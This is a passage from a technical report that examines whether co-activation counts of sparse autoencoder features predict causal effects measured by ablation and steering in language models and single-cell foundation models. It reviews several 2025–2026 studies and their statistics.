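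In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that components that seem to start compensating after an ablation were already opposing the removed signal in the normal run, and that the ablation only releases this opposition. This kind of backup is active before the ablation, so unlike Q, it could co-fire with the feature whose loss it offsets.

### Two exclusion rules

Despite these errors, counts alone can rule out some relations. The argument, worked out for this report, assumes that the researcher zero-ablates a feature on every token of a sequence, leaves the autoencoder's error term in place (as in the interventions that Guo and colleagues analyze), and runs the later layers as usual.

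If feature i and a later feature j never fire in the same sequence in the tested inputs, ablating i cannot lower j on any of those inputs. Ablating i has no effect unless i fires somewhere in the sequence, because otherwise the ablation subtracts zero everywhere. Feature j can fall at token t only if it fired there, because activations are never negative.

Ablating i can still *raise* j, because a rise only requires i to fire. Rises are common in some dictionaries. In Li's five TopK pairs, when an ablation changed which features were active, the features it switched on accounted for 33% to 39% of the squared change in activations. Part of this occurs because a TopK autoencoder replaces any feature that drops out with another.

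In left-to-right models, a token can affect only itself and later tokens, so the source must fire at or before the token where the target's activation falls. If the target always fires before the source in the sequences they share, the rule also excludes a fall for that pair.

**Joint effects.** Let i and j be two features in the same dictionary, and let E measure the effect of an ablation on any later feature or output. If j does not fire on an input, ablating it subtracts zero. Then E(j) = 0 and E(i and j) = E(i), so

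joint effect = E(i) − E(i) − 0 = 0

The same holds if i does not fire, so a nonzero joint effect on an input requires both features to fire on that input. Both must fire at the ablated token if the researcher ablates only one, or somewhere in the sequence if the ablation covers all of it.

The features must be in the same layer because ablating an earlier feature can switch on a later one, as it does with A and Q. Setting the later feature to zero then removes activity that was absent from the normal run. A researcher could extend the rule to different layers by subtracting only the later feature's activation in the normal run, but this would not detect a silent backup.

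### Where the rules fail

The rule for falls requires counts by sequence, because attention carries information between tokens. For example, one feature might fire on opening quotation marks and a later feature on the words inside the quotation. The two never fire on the same token, but ablating the first could switch off the second. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore defines the attribution from one feature to another for every pair of token positions. Same-token counts are enough only if the experimenter holds fixed the outputs of all attention layers between the two features.

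The counts must also include every activation above zero. Clarke and colleagues set a minimum activation and exclude some tokens, so a count of zero in their data does not rule out weak co-activations or effects that start at an excluded token.

Both rules hold only if the intervention does not turn on features that were off, and steering does turn them on. Adding A to the 900 tokens where it is off switches Q off on all of them, even though A and Q never co-fire. The same intervention switches S on at the 850 tokens where neither A nor C is active, which reveals the dependence that ablating A missed. Mueller recommends both removing a component where it is active and adding it where it is not. A researcher who does both will miss fewer causes but can no longer use co-activation counts to exclude pairs.

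Mean ablation breaks the condition in a less obvious way. A's average activation is 0.1, so mean ablation lowers A from 1 to 0.1 on 100 tokens and raises it from 0 to 0.1 on the other 900. On those 900 tokens, Q falls from 1 to 0.8. Mueller considers zero ablation unprincipled in general but makes an exception for autoencoder features, because their default value is zero.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two versions of resample ablation, which replaces a feature's activation with values drawn from its own distribution. The first replaces the activation at every token, so it can switch silent features on, and neither rule applies. The second draws only nonzero values and uses them only where the feature already fires, so both rules apply.

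Neither rule covers inputs outside the sample. If two features co-fire in none of N randomly drawn sequences, then with 95% confidence they co-fire in fewer than about 3/N of similar sequences. This bound does not apply to other kinds of text, where the features may co-fire often.

Co-firing does not establish any relation between features, although its absence can rule out falls and joint effects. Suppose B fired on exactly the same 100 tokens as A. A network in which P copies A and one in which P copies B would then produce identical recordings, so no score computed from those recordings could distinguish the two networks. Ablating B would distinguish them, because P would fall only in the network where it copies B. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) likewise holds that a causal claim requires intervening on the feature and measuring the change.

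In large samples, few pairs have a sequence count of zero. Two independent features that each fire on one token in 100,000 are expected to share about 25 of the 3.9 million blocks of 256 tokens in a billion tokens of text. A count of zero is likely only for features that share blocks less often than chance predicts, for example because they belong to different kinds of text. In a test set of 10,000 blocks, the expected number of shared blocks is 0.07, so most such pairs have a count of zero and the rules exclude falls and joint effects for them, but only on those 10,000 blocks.

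## Observational scores tested against interventions on the output

The invented network shows that recorded activations can mislead. Guo and colleagues measured how often this happens in real language models when the activations are used to judge a single feature's effect on the model's output. They scored features from recorded data, intervened on the same features in four models, and compared the scores with the effects of the interventions. They also proved two results about why the two disagree.

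### What recorded activations leave open

Proposition 1 in their paper concerns edits that move the activation vector in a direction in which the recordings never varied. Recorded data do not determine the effect of such an edit. In the invented network, for example, recordings cannot show whether P copies A or B if the two always fire together. The recordings are equally compatible with the formula

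P = A + t(B − A)

for any number t, because B − A is zero in every recording. Ablating B moves the pair from (1, 1) to (1, 0), where the formula gives 1 − t. The ablation could therefore lower P by any amount, raise it or leave it alone.

The proof does the same for a whole activation vector and the model's output. It adds a linear term to the model's true response, and this term is zero on every recorded activation but nonzero along the edit. A researcher with access to the model's weights can tell the two responses apart by computing the gradient, which gives the slope in every direction.

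How much the proposition matters depends on the amount of data. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose differences span at most ten directions. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A co-activation screen uses millions of tokens, whose activation vectors may well vary in all of their few thousand dimensions. If they do, the proposition would not apply to edits at a single token. But co-activation counts retain much less information than the full vectors, and a large edit can still move a vector to a region that contains no vectors from the recorded text.

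### Three sources of error in a fitted slope

Most scores from recorded data rank features without predicting how much an intervention will change the output. To get a prediction, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which is a least-squares line relating the output to the feature's score at the last token of the prompt. (The score is the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's decoder direction.) The predicted change is the line's slope times the average amount by which the edit changes the score. Their Theorem 1 compares this prediction with the attribution, the average over prompts of the edit multiplied by the gradient:

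predicted change − attribution = S + V − C

S, the Stein residual, arises when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose the activation is a single number x that is −1 or 1 equally often, and the output is x³. The line through the two recorded points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points.

V, the omitted-variable term, arises when the edit does not change everything that usually changes with the feature. If two coordinates are always equal and only the second affects the output, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, but changing the first alone does not affect the output. The same kind of confounding links B to P in the invented network.

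C is the covariance between the edit and the gradient, and it arises when ablation removes most where the model is most sensitive. Suppose x is equally often 0 and 2, and the output is x²/4. Zero ablation changes x by −1 on average, and the average gradient is ½, so multiplying the averages gives an estimated effect of −½. But the edit and the gradient are both zero when x is 0, and they are −2 and 1 when x is 2. Their average product is therefore −1, which makes C −½. For steering, C is zero because the edit is the same on every prompt.

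The table adds the actual average change in the output to these three examples.

| Term | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | −1 or 1 | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| V | two equal coordinates | second coordinate | add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | set to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

In the last row, the probe is right and the attribution is twice the actual change. Attribution applies the slope at the starting point to the whole edit, so it needs checking against real interventions just as the probe does.

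### Results in four models

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a public autoencoder of between 16,384 and 131,072 features at one layer. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, completing a sentence with the right name, and adding and subtracting numbers. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and made all measurements on 1,755 others. Among these, they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted across all prompts mostly picks up differences in answer and length.

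They selected features with FDFI, an importance score that accounts for the dependence between features. This left 756 feature-task pairs with enough data to analyze.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature–task combinations | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Median ratio of attribution to probe slope, in steering | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Gradient predicts the sign of an ablation's effect | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
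| Probe predicts the sign of an ablation's effect | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Probe predicts almost no change, but the attribution is not negligible | 37% | 30% | 29% | 4% |

The probe slopes are far too steep. Noise in the slopes could produce small ratios by itself, so Guo and colleagues simulated the case where each true slope equaled the attribution. The median ratio would then have been between 6.7% and 22.6%. In every model, all 20,000 simulated medians exceeded the observed one. The gap also appeared with a second autoencoder in the three models that had a suitable one.

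The sign results cover single-feature ablations that had some effect. The probe gets 17% to 35% of these signs right, while random guessing would get half. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero for any feature that doesn't fire at the last token, the only one it reads. Such features account for almost all the cases in the table's last row. When the probe predicts more than a negligible change, its sign agrees with the attribution's in about two thirds of cases, according to their counts. The probe therefore carries some information about the sign, and much of its failure comes from reading a single token. Same-token co-activation counts have a similar weakness.

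In steering experiments, the attribution matched the measured effect of very small steps almost exactly. This match was nearly guaranteed because the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so larger steps are a better test. When the added direction was as strong as the feature's largest recorded activation, the attribution had the right sign in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and on how the features were selected, compared with 50% to 83% for the probe slope. At five times that strength, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 65% to 74% of the features that FDFI selected.

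### Rankings

A screen has to rank candidates well, but it doesn't have to predict the size or sign of an effect. Guo and colleagues checked which measure ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first among those FDFI had already selected. The attribution did so in 16 of 28 comparisons, the FDFI score in 3 and the probe slope in 1. This comparison puts FDFI at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a score that has already been used to remove weak candidates is often less able to rank the rest.

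Guo and colleagues also used each measure to select up to ten features per task and ablated each set on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in every combination of model and task. The attribution sets also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in three of the four models, but not in Gemma 2 2B. Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their main results.

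Observational scores can also select very different features from each other. On average, at most 3% of the features with the steepest probe slopes were also in FDFI's selection for the same task, so switching between these scores would change almost all of the features a researcher tests.

In the earlier "Turkish" example, the 23rd feature in FDFI's ranking mattered more than the first. Ablating the first feature changed the activations four times as much but had less effect on the answer. A single backward pass predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, using a rule that required a task on which the set of features selected by attribution had beaten the set selected by FDFI, and only one candidate qualified.

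One planned test examined the joint effect of ablating a set of features. The gradient's prediction differed from the actual effect, partly because each feature's own effect is nonlinear and partly because the features interact. The test required interactions to account for more than half of this difference in at least three models, but they did so only in Gemma 2 9B.

### From outputs to pairs

None of these experiments tests whether one feature influences another, so they apply to screens for feature pairs only by analogy. The mathematical results carry over more readily than the percentages, because a later feature's score, before the activation function sets low scores to zero, is a smooth function of the earlier activation vector, just as the answer's log-probability is. Proposition 1 and Theorem 1 apply to that score under the same conditions. They do not apply directly to the later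 feature's activation in a JumpReLU or TopK autoencoder, because that activation is not a smooth function of the earlier vector.

The percentages depend on the tasks, on probes that read only the last token and on the features selected for testing. A co-activation screen does not predict the size of an effect, so it cannot overestimate that size thirtyfold. Like the scores in these experiments, however, it ranks candidates by how they vary together in recorded text. The ranking results are therefore more relevant, and they suggest that many of the strongest causal edges will not have the highest co-activation scores. They do not show how many would fall below a cutoff. Guo and colleagues still consider observational scores useful for finding candidates, provided that claims about an intervention are based on evidence from that intervention.

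### Matched features that never fire

In a real model, researchers have no independent list of what the features should represent. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a toy network that compresses 32 input variables into 8 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network learned to represent 22 of the variables and dropped the other 10. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 features on the compressed vectors and matched each of the 22 variables to the feature whose decoder direction was closest to the variable's own, ignoring sign. This measure of closeness depends on geometry, not co-activation, but neither requires an intervention.

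Bal then switched on one variable at a time and ablated the matched feature. In a well-trained autoencoder with 4 features active at a time, the ablation typically changed that variable's output 169 times as much as the average change in the other outputs. But for 2 of the 22 variables, it had no effect because the matched feature never fired. This happened for 17 of the 22 in a deliberately degraded autoencoder with 13 features active at a time.

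The 77% overstates how often a geometric screen would fail. Bal writes in the abstract that these features passed a standard cutoff of 0.90 cosine similarity, but only one of the 17 did. When Bal later retrained both autoencoders with a fully reproducible procedure, 18 of the 22 matches in the degraded one passed the cutoff, and 3 of those 18 (17%) never fired. In the well-trained one, 2 of 22 never fired, the same as before. The original and retrained versions of the degraded autoencoder are hardly comparable, though, because the original recovered only about 11% of the variables at that cutoff.

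The inert matches in the well-trained autoencoder arose because the toy network stored some pairs of variables as opposite directions on a single line, and the autoencoder learned one feature for each line. Since activations are never negative, the feature fires for one variable and is inactive for the other, although its direction matches both almost perfectly. Steering the feature in the negative direction still raised the second variable's output strongly, in one case by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

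Bal calls a match inert if the matched feature never fires, so counting how often the feature fires when its variable is present would catch every inert match. This count is a form of co-activation. A co-activation screen would therefore remove these errors from a geometric screen if the goal is to find ablation effects, but it would discard some of the most effective directions if the goal is steering.

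Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 Small with 83 hand-written concepts. Only 7 matches passed a lower cutoff of 0.5, and one of the matched features never fired. One in seven is compatible with a true rate of such failures from below 1% to almost 60%.

### Steering with correlated concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, controlled the text instead of the network. They generated 382,884 sentences from a grammar, with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could set the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, as high as 1. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B for these sentences, then tested them on 1,007 sentences in which these concepts were uncorrelated.

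The concepts were well separated by correlational measures. Most features carried information about only one concept, though capturing a concept well usually took at least ten features. When two concepts had a correlation above 0.5 in the training text, most methods were worse at isolating them.

For the steering test, Mueller and colleagues chose one feature for each concept value by attribution, because earlier work had found that features that detect a concept often differ from those that control it. They set the feature to five times its largest activation and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept. The selectivity score divides the change in the intended value by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. For standard ReLU autoencoders, the score averaged about 0.3 in Pythia-70M and 0.25 in Gemma 2 2B. Since the sum covers seven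 to nine values, a typical unrelated value moved about half as far as the intended one.

These averages were almost the same whether the training correlation was 0.1 or 0.9, so the side effects do not come mainly from concepts that co-occurred in the autoencoder's training text. A feature that tracks one concept in recorded text can therefore influence another concept that it does not track, which a screen based on correlation would tend to miss. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured concepts through probes, not through later features. The steering was also very strong. Guo and colleagues found that effects at five times the largest activation often departed far from what the gradient predicts, so weaker and more natural changes may have fewer side effects.

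Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum explained 93% to 100% of the variation in the combined effect, even with autoencoders trained on concepts that correlated at 0.9. Interactions between features were therefore small, in line with what Ma, Mei and Sala found when they ablated features that were active together. But this measure can be close to 100% even when a few pairs interact strongly, and the experiment covered only features for a handful of concepts.

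## Groups of co-firing features ablated together

Mueller and colleagues used attribution to choose which features to steer, while Deng and colleagues, in a paper at the ACL conference in July 2026, used co-activation. Deng and colleagues then ablated and amplified whole groups of features at once, which makes their experiment the most direct test of what a co-activation screen can find in a language model.

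### From prompts to groups

They asked Gemma 2 2B three kinds of questions, each combining a concept with a relation. The questions cover the capital, currency and main language of 10 countries; the Spanish, French and German translations of 11 English words; and five transformations of eight verbs (synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalized form and first letter). The model answers all of them correctly. Each prompt starts with three solved examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima."

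Deng and colleagues built groups from each prompt by linking correlated features in neighboring layers, using the thresholds described earlier. Some links may simply connect features that represent the same information, because the residual stream carries one layer's output to the next.

Next, they ablated each group and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For most questions, only two or three groups had a large effect. The other groups also consisted of highly correlated features, so strong correlation alone was a poor guide to which groups affected the answer.

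They then chose by hand which groups represent which concept or relation. Published descriptions of the features were little help, since none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. For the country questions, they looked for ablations that changed the answer systematically. On the prompt about China's capital, the model gives "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After they ablated the group for China, the top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), so the model still named capitals, but of other countries. After they ablated the group for capitals instead, no answer had a probability above 12%, and "China" was slightly ahead of "Beijing".

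For translations and verbs, no single group worked this well, so they merged several groups with large effects. For countries and translations, they kept only the features that recurred across all prompts about the same concept or relation.

### Steering with whole groups

Deng and colleagues tested the groups by ablating the group for one concept in a question and amplifying the group for a different concept. For example, in a question about China's capital, they ablated the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, and the intervention succeeded if the model answered "Abuja". They amplified each feature to a fixed fraction of its highest recorded activation. The test questions were worded differently from the prompts that produced the groups and contained no solved examples.

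| What the intervention replaces | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The country results held up in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. The verb results were poor mainly because amplifying the groups for synonyms, antonyms and past tense never produced the intended answer. Amplifying the group for first letters produced it in 81% of cases.

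These rates are somewhat optimistic because Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strengths that worked best on the same questions. Only a narrow range of strengths worked well. Replacing the country succeeded in 96% of cases at a strength of 0.1, but in only 54% at 0.2 and 22% at 0.25. In addition, 12 of the 270 country replacements could succeed without changing the answer, because both countries have the same one, as the UK and the USA do for language.

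Groups worked better than single features. When Deng and colleagues used only the feature whose ablation had the largest effect for each concept or relation, the success rates on country facts fell from 96%, 93% and 90% to 83%, 83% and 75%. They conclude that the model spreads a concept over many features. But single features still achieved most of the groups' success rates. A group also changes the activations more in total than one of its members does at the same strength, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from combining the right features and how much from the larger change.

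They also checked for side effects by ablating each group and asking unrelated questions. Ablating the groups for country facts left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Ablating the verb groups lowered accuracy much more, to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions.

### Discarded pairs and single links

All these interventions act on features that passed the screen, so they can't be used to estimate its recall. Features that were never among the five most active at any token, or that had no strongly correlated partner, could influence the answers just as much. The 1% limit on firing rates certainly removed features with large effects, because ablating frequently firing features in preliminary experiments made the model's output incoherent.

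The results also do not show which links inside a group are causal. Suppose a group has features A, B and C in successive layers, with links from A to B and from B to C, but the answer depends only on C. Ablating all three features would still remove the answer, and amplifying them would still steer the model, even if A has no influence on B and B has none on C, because both edits change C directly.

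Deng and colleagues ablated the members of each group one at a time, but they measured the effect on the model's output. In the groups for capitals, currencies and languages, features in later layers had larger effects. This helps identify the members that matter, but testing a link requires ablating the earlier feature alone and measuring the later one. A group with 20 links would need at most 20 of these ablations, which take little compute compared with the search that produced the group.

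The researchers picked country groups because ablating them changed the answer in the expected way, and then showed that the same groups could steer the answer. The steering result tests the chosen groups on new wording, but its success rates reflect the correlation filter, an ablation test and human judgment together, so they don't show how well co-activation alone identifies such groups.

### Matched random groups

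To find out what the correlation links contribute, a researcher needs to compare each group with other groups of the same size. Groups drawn at random from the dictionary would be a poor control. If 100 of 16,384 features are active at a token, a random group of ten contains on average 0.06 active features, so ablating it usually changes nothing. The control features need to fire about as often and as strongly as the features in the group, because ablation subtracts each feature's direction in proportion to its activation.

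*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* includes a control of this kind. The experiments use Gemma 2 2B with three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each at layer 12, and four tasks that the model has to work out from the prompt:

- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random word sequence
- giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words
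- completing invented rules, such as "every storpist is a stopin"
- translating a word after several examples.

Each task has 50,000 examples from 1,000 prompt families, and the model answers all of them correctly before any ablation. For each task, the researchers selected the features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of all examples, and in at least 90% of the examples within at least 90% of the families. This rule selects features by how regularly they fire, but it also guarantees that they co-fire, because two features that are each active in at least 90% of the examples must be active together in at least 80%.

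The rule selected between 4 and 78 features per task and dictionary. The researchers ablated each set at the last token and left the autoencoder's error term in place. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size, matched on how often and how strongly their features fire. The table shows the accuracy after ablating the selected set, then the average for the random sets, with the number of features in brackets.

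| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% vs. 98.3% (5) | 65.1% vs. 95.7% (5) | 64.3% vs. 95.8% (4) |
| Labels | 76.5% vs. 93.4% (25) | 18.4% vs. 93.6% (9) | 19.9% vs. 94.7% (14) |
| Invented rules | 71.3% vs. 94.4% (78) | 47.1% vs. 95.7% (22) | 17.9% vs. 92.1% (20) |
| Translation | 89.9% vs. 98.7% (27) | 72.9% vs. 98.2% (14) | 66.0% vs. 97.5% (16) |

In all 12 cases, removing the selected set left accuracy at least four standard deviations below the average for the random sets. The size of the gap varies a lot, though. In the ReLU dictionary, removing the five features selected for copying lowered accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points more than removing five matched features.

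Ablating the random sets lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 points, so some damage comes simply from removing active features. Without this control, a researcher could mistake a five-point drop for evidence that a group has a special role.

The random sets cannot match the selected set perfectly, because every feature that met the activity rule was selected and the controls come from features that fell short of it. The comparison also does not isolate co-firing. If the random sets fire almost as regularly on the task as the selected ones, they must also co-fire in most examples, since two features that are each active in 85% of examples are active together in at least 70%. In that case, the random sets are groups of co-firing features with little effect on the task, which suggests that frequent co-firing is not enough to identify the features that matter.

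A control for Deng and colleagues' groups could separate the two more cleanly, because rarer features can have the same firing rate without firing on the same tokens. For each group, a researcher could choose features from the same layers that are about as active in the same prompt but have no pairwise correlation above 0.9. If amplifying these features for Nigeria produced "Abuja" almost as often, strong activity on the right prompt would explain most of the success. General damage could not explain it, because damage rarely produces a specific correct answer. The drops in accuracy after ablating the verb groups are harder to interpret, since matched groups of the same size might do similar damage.

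### Co-firing and joint effects

Ablating a group raises a further question, which is whether its members interact or merely add up. For two features in the same dictionary, ablated at a single token, the joint effect is zero unless both fire there, as the earlier section on exclusion rules showed. Over N tokens, it follows that

average joint effect = (n_ij / N) × (average joint effect where both fire)

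where n_ij is the number of tokens on which both fire. Co-activation counts supply the first factor exactly but do not determine the second. A pair that co-fires on 10,000 tokens with a joint effect of 0.001 each time has the same average as a pair that co-fires on 10 tokens with a joint effect of 1. Ranking pairs by raw counts therefore works well if the second factor varies little between pairs, and badly if it varies by orders of magnitude. A score such as PMI, which corrects for firing rates, loses even this direct connection to the average joint effect.

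Measuring the second factor requires interventions on pairs with very different co-firing rates. The closest available comparison uses a learned quantity instead. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, changed the decoder of a sparse autoencoder so that it can represent combinations of features. An ordinary decoder has to describe "Starbucks" either with a dedicated feature or as the sum of a "star" direction and a "coffee" direction. Their decoder adds a correction for each pair,

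x̂ = b + Σ_i z_i a_i + λ₂ Σ_{i,j} z_i z_j b_ij + (terms for triples)

where z_i is the activation of feature i, a_i is its ordinary direction, and b_ij is an extra direction for the pair. The interaction strength of a pair is the length of λ₂ b_ij. Koromilas and colleagues trained this autoencoder on GPT-2 Small with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, and counted how often each pair co-fired in a million web texts. The correlation between interaction strength and co-occurrence was 0.06. For comparison, the covariance of activations in an ordinary autoencoder had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence.

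Koromilas and colleagues infer that the pair terms capture how meanings combine, largely independently of how often features occur together. The frequent pairs that a co-activation screen picks out may therefore not be the ones that need a correction. But interaction strength is a property of the trained decoder and is computed without intervening on the language model. It measures how much the decoder can add to its reconstruction when two features fire, while their joint effect depends on what later layers do with the activation.

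The 0.06 is also hard to interpret as a measure of reconstruction. The pair term is z_i z_j b_ij, but the strength is only the length of b_ij, so it leaves out how active the two features are. If they never co-fire, the term is always zero and training doesn't directly constrain the length of b_ij. The length still isn't zero, because the decoder builds the corrections for all 134 million pairs from a small number of shared components. Arbitrary values for such pairs would weaken any correlation with co-occurrence. The 0.82 is unsurprising, because the covariance of two features that rarely fire comes mostly from the tokens on which they co-fire.

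Koromilas and colleagues did intervene on GPT-2's activations in a separate experiment. For each of 27 combined concepts, they added the ordinary directions of two features, such as "Canada" and "oil" for the Keystone pipeline. The target word rose in the model's ranking of next words in 230 of 324 cases and fell in 3. For 21 of the 27 concepts, directions from the new autoencoder worked better than those from an ordinary one. But they did not test each direction alone or use b_ij. The experiment therefore shows that adding two directions together can steer the model toward a combined concept, which could happen without any joint effect.

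### How much behavior depends on pairs

Ma and colleagues measured joint effects by intervention. They took the 16 most active features at one layer and token and removed random subsets of them, keeping each feature with probability one half and holding the rest of the activation fixed, including the error term. They then asked how much of the variation in the model's output a sum of single-feature effects could explain.

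The pair terms in their analysis are closely related to the joint effect defined at the start of this report. If g(S) is the output when the features in S remain, the basic quantity for features i and j is

g(S with i and j) − g(S with i) − g(S with j) + g(S with neither)

When S contains all the other features, this is exactly the joint effect of ablating i and j in the normal run. Ma and colleagues average it over random subsets S of the other 14 features. They prove that

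share of variation due to pairs = (1 / 16V) × Σ (average joint effect)²

where V is the variance of the output over all subsets and the sum runs over the 120 pairs.

At one later layer in each of three models, the median share that single effects could not explain ranged from 1.5%, for completing a sentence with the right name in Mistral 7B, to 8.2%, for choosing a gendered pronoun in Llama 3.1 8B.

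Even when pairs explain only a small share of the variation, that share can come from many weak interactions or a few strong ones, and the total does not show which. Suppose single effects explain 95% of the variation, spread equally over the 16 features, and pairs explain 3%, spread equally over the 120 pairs. Each joint effect would then be about an eighth as large as a single effect. The same 3% could also come from a handful of pairs with strong joint effects.

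Interactions mattered more in earlier layers, where more of the model's computation is still to come. Across three tasks in the three models, single effects left 11% to 28% of the variation unexplained at the earliest layer tested. This share was lower at the last layer tested in eight of the nine cases, but for simple copying in Llama it rose from 20% to 26%. Pairs accounted for an estimated 34% to 69% of the unexplained variation in the earliest layers and 71% to 86% in the last. These estimates are rougher than the comparisons of rankings, because the variation left after fitting pairs still changed noticeably with the number of subsets used.

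To check whether near-additivity is specific to autoencoder features, Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into random combinations with the same total. In all 18 comparisons, single effects explained the output better with the original features than with the mixtures. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, single effects left 2.2% unexplained with the original features and 12% with the mixtures. The features therefore behave more like separate units than arbitrary directions in the same space do.

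The pair terms still help a researcher choose the best combination of features. Subsets chosen using only single effects fell short of the best one by an average of 2.7% of the range between the best and worst subsets. With pair terms, the shortfall was 0.5%.

In each test, all 120 feature pairs co-fired at the tested token, but single-feature effects still accounted for most of the output. So co-firing at a token is weak evidence of a strong joint effect there. The study did not compare joint effects with how often the same pairs co-fire in other text, so it does not show whether pairs with higher co-activation scores have stronger joint effects.

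Steering gave very different results. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features, each from a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B, added them in 1,024 combinations, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. A model with only single-feature effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding pair terms reduced this to 39%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.78. Steering adds a direction whether or not the feature fires, so these joint effects do not require co-firing, and a co-activation screen could easily miss them. Mueller and colleagues found almost additive effects when they steered two features at once, but they combined fewer features and measured concepts with probes. Accuracy is also less likely than probe measurements to respond additively, because an answer changes only when another option overtakes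 it.

### Pairs and triplets in Geneformer

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated pairs and triplets of features in Geneformer, a transformer that reads the genes active in a cell instead of words. Each of his eight triplets had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven triplets, all three features related to the same biological pathway, such as cell division or metabolism. The eighth combined DNA repair with cell division. He ablated every combination of each triplet's features in 200 cells and measured how features at layer 17 changed.

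He summarized each result as a ratio,

R = |d_ABC| / ( |d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C| )

where d is the average change in a later feature divided by its standard deviation. The ratio was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets on average. Among 5,000 cases in which at least one ablation had a significant effect, the combined effect was larger than the sum in only 7. It was smaller in 4,703 and about equal in 290.

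The low ratios don't establish either of the two conclusions Kendiukhov draws from them. The first is that features from the same pathway are redundant, meaning that they carry copies of the same information. The second is that the model has no logic gates that need several of these features at once. A few simple cases with two features show why neither conclusion follows.

| Relation of A and B to the later feature | Effect of ablating A | Effect of ablating B | Effect of ablating both | Ratio |
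|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A acts only through B | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A raises it, B lowers it, and the effects add | −3 | +1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Either A or B is enough | 0 | 0 | −1 | no upper limit |

A gate that needs both features produces a low ratio, so low ratios don't rule out such gates. Features that can replace each other produce a high ratio, because ablating either one alone has little effect. High ratios are rare, which is evidence against the tested features strongly backing each other up. Because the denominator ignores the signs of the effects, the formula also treats opposite effects as an interaction even when they add exactly.

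Chains, in which one feature affects another in a later layer, probably explain some of the low ratios. The features in each triplet come from different layers, and ablating single features at layer 5 changed many features in later layers. If ablating the layer-0 feature weakens the layer-5 feature, ablating the layer-5 feature as well does less additional damage. The rule that joint effects require co-firing applies only to features in the same dictionary, so it does not cover these cross-layer triplets.

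Kendiukhov chose the features by pathway and layer, without regard to how often they fire together, so the experiment does not test whether co-firing predicts joint effects. Sharing a pathway also made no visible difference. The triplet that combined two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, close to the average of 0.59 for the seven single-pathway triplets.

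## Co-activation graphs compared with ablation graphs in single-cell models

Kendiukhov's triplets belong to a series of studies that map the same kind of features both by counting co-activations and by ablation. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared the two maps and found that 91% to 95% of the features affected by ablation are also targets in the co-activation map. Almost every feature is a co-activation target, so this overlap is no better than chance and does not support his claim that it validates both methods. The ablation results are still useful for judging a screen, because they show how common causal edges are and how often ablation lowers or raises a target's activation.

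### Building the two graphs

Geneformer is an 18-layer transformer that represents a cell as a list of its genes, ranked by activity. scGPT has 12 layers and takes each gene together with its measured activity as input. Each gene is one token, and the cells used for Geneformer average about 2,028 tokens. Kendiukhov's TopK autoencoders keep 32 features per token, out of 4,608 per layer in Geneformer and 2,048 in scGPT. An average Geneformer feature therefore fires on 0.7% of tokens, or about 14 times per cell.

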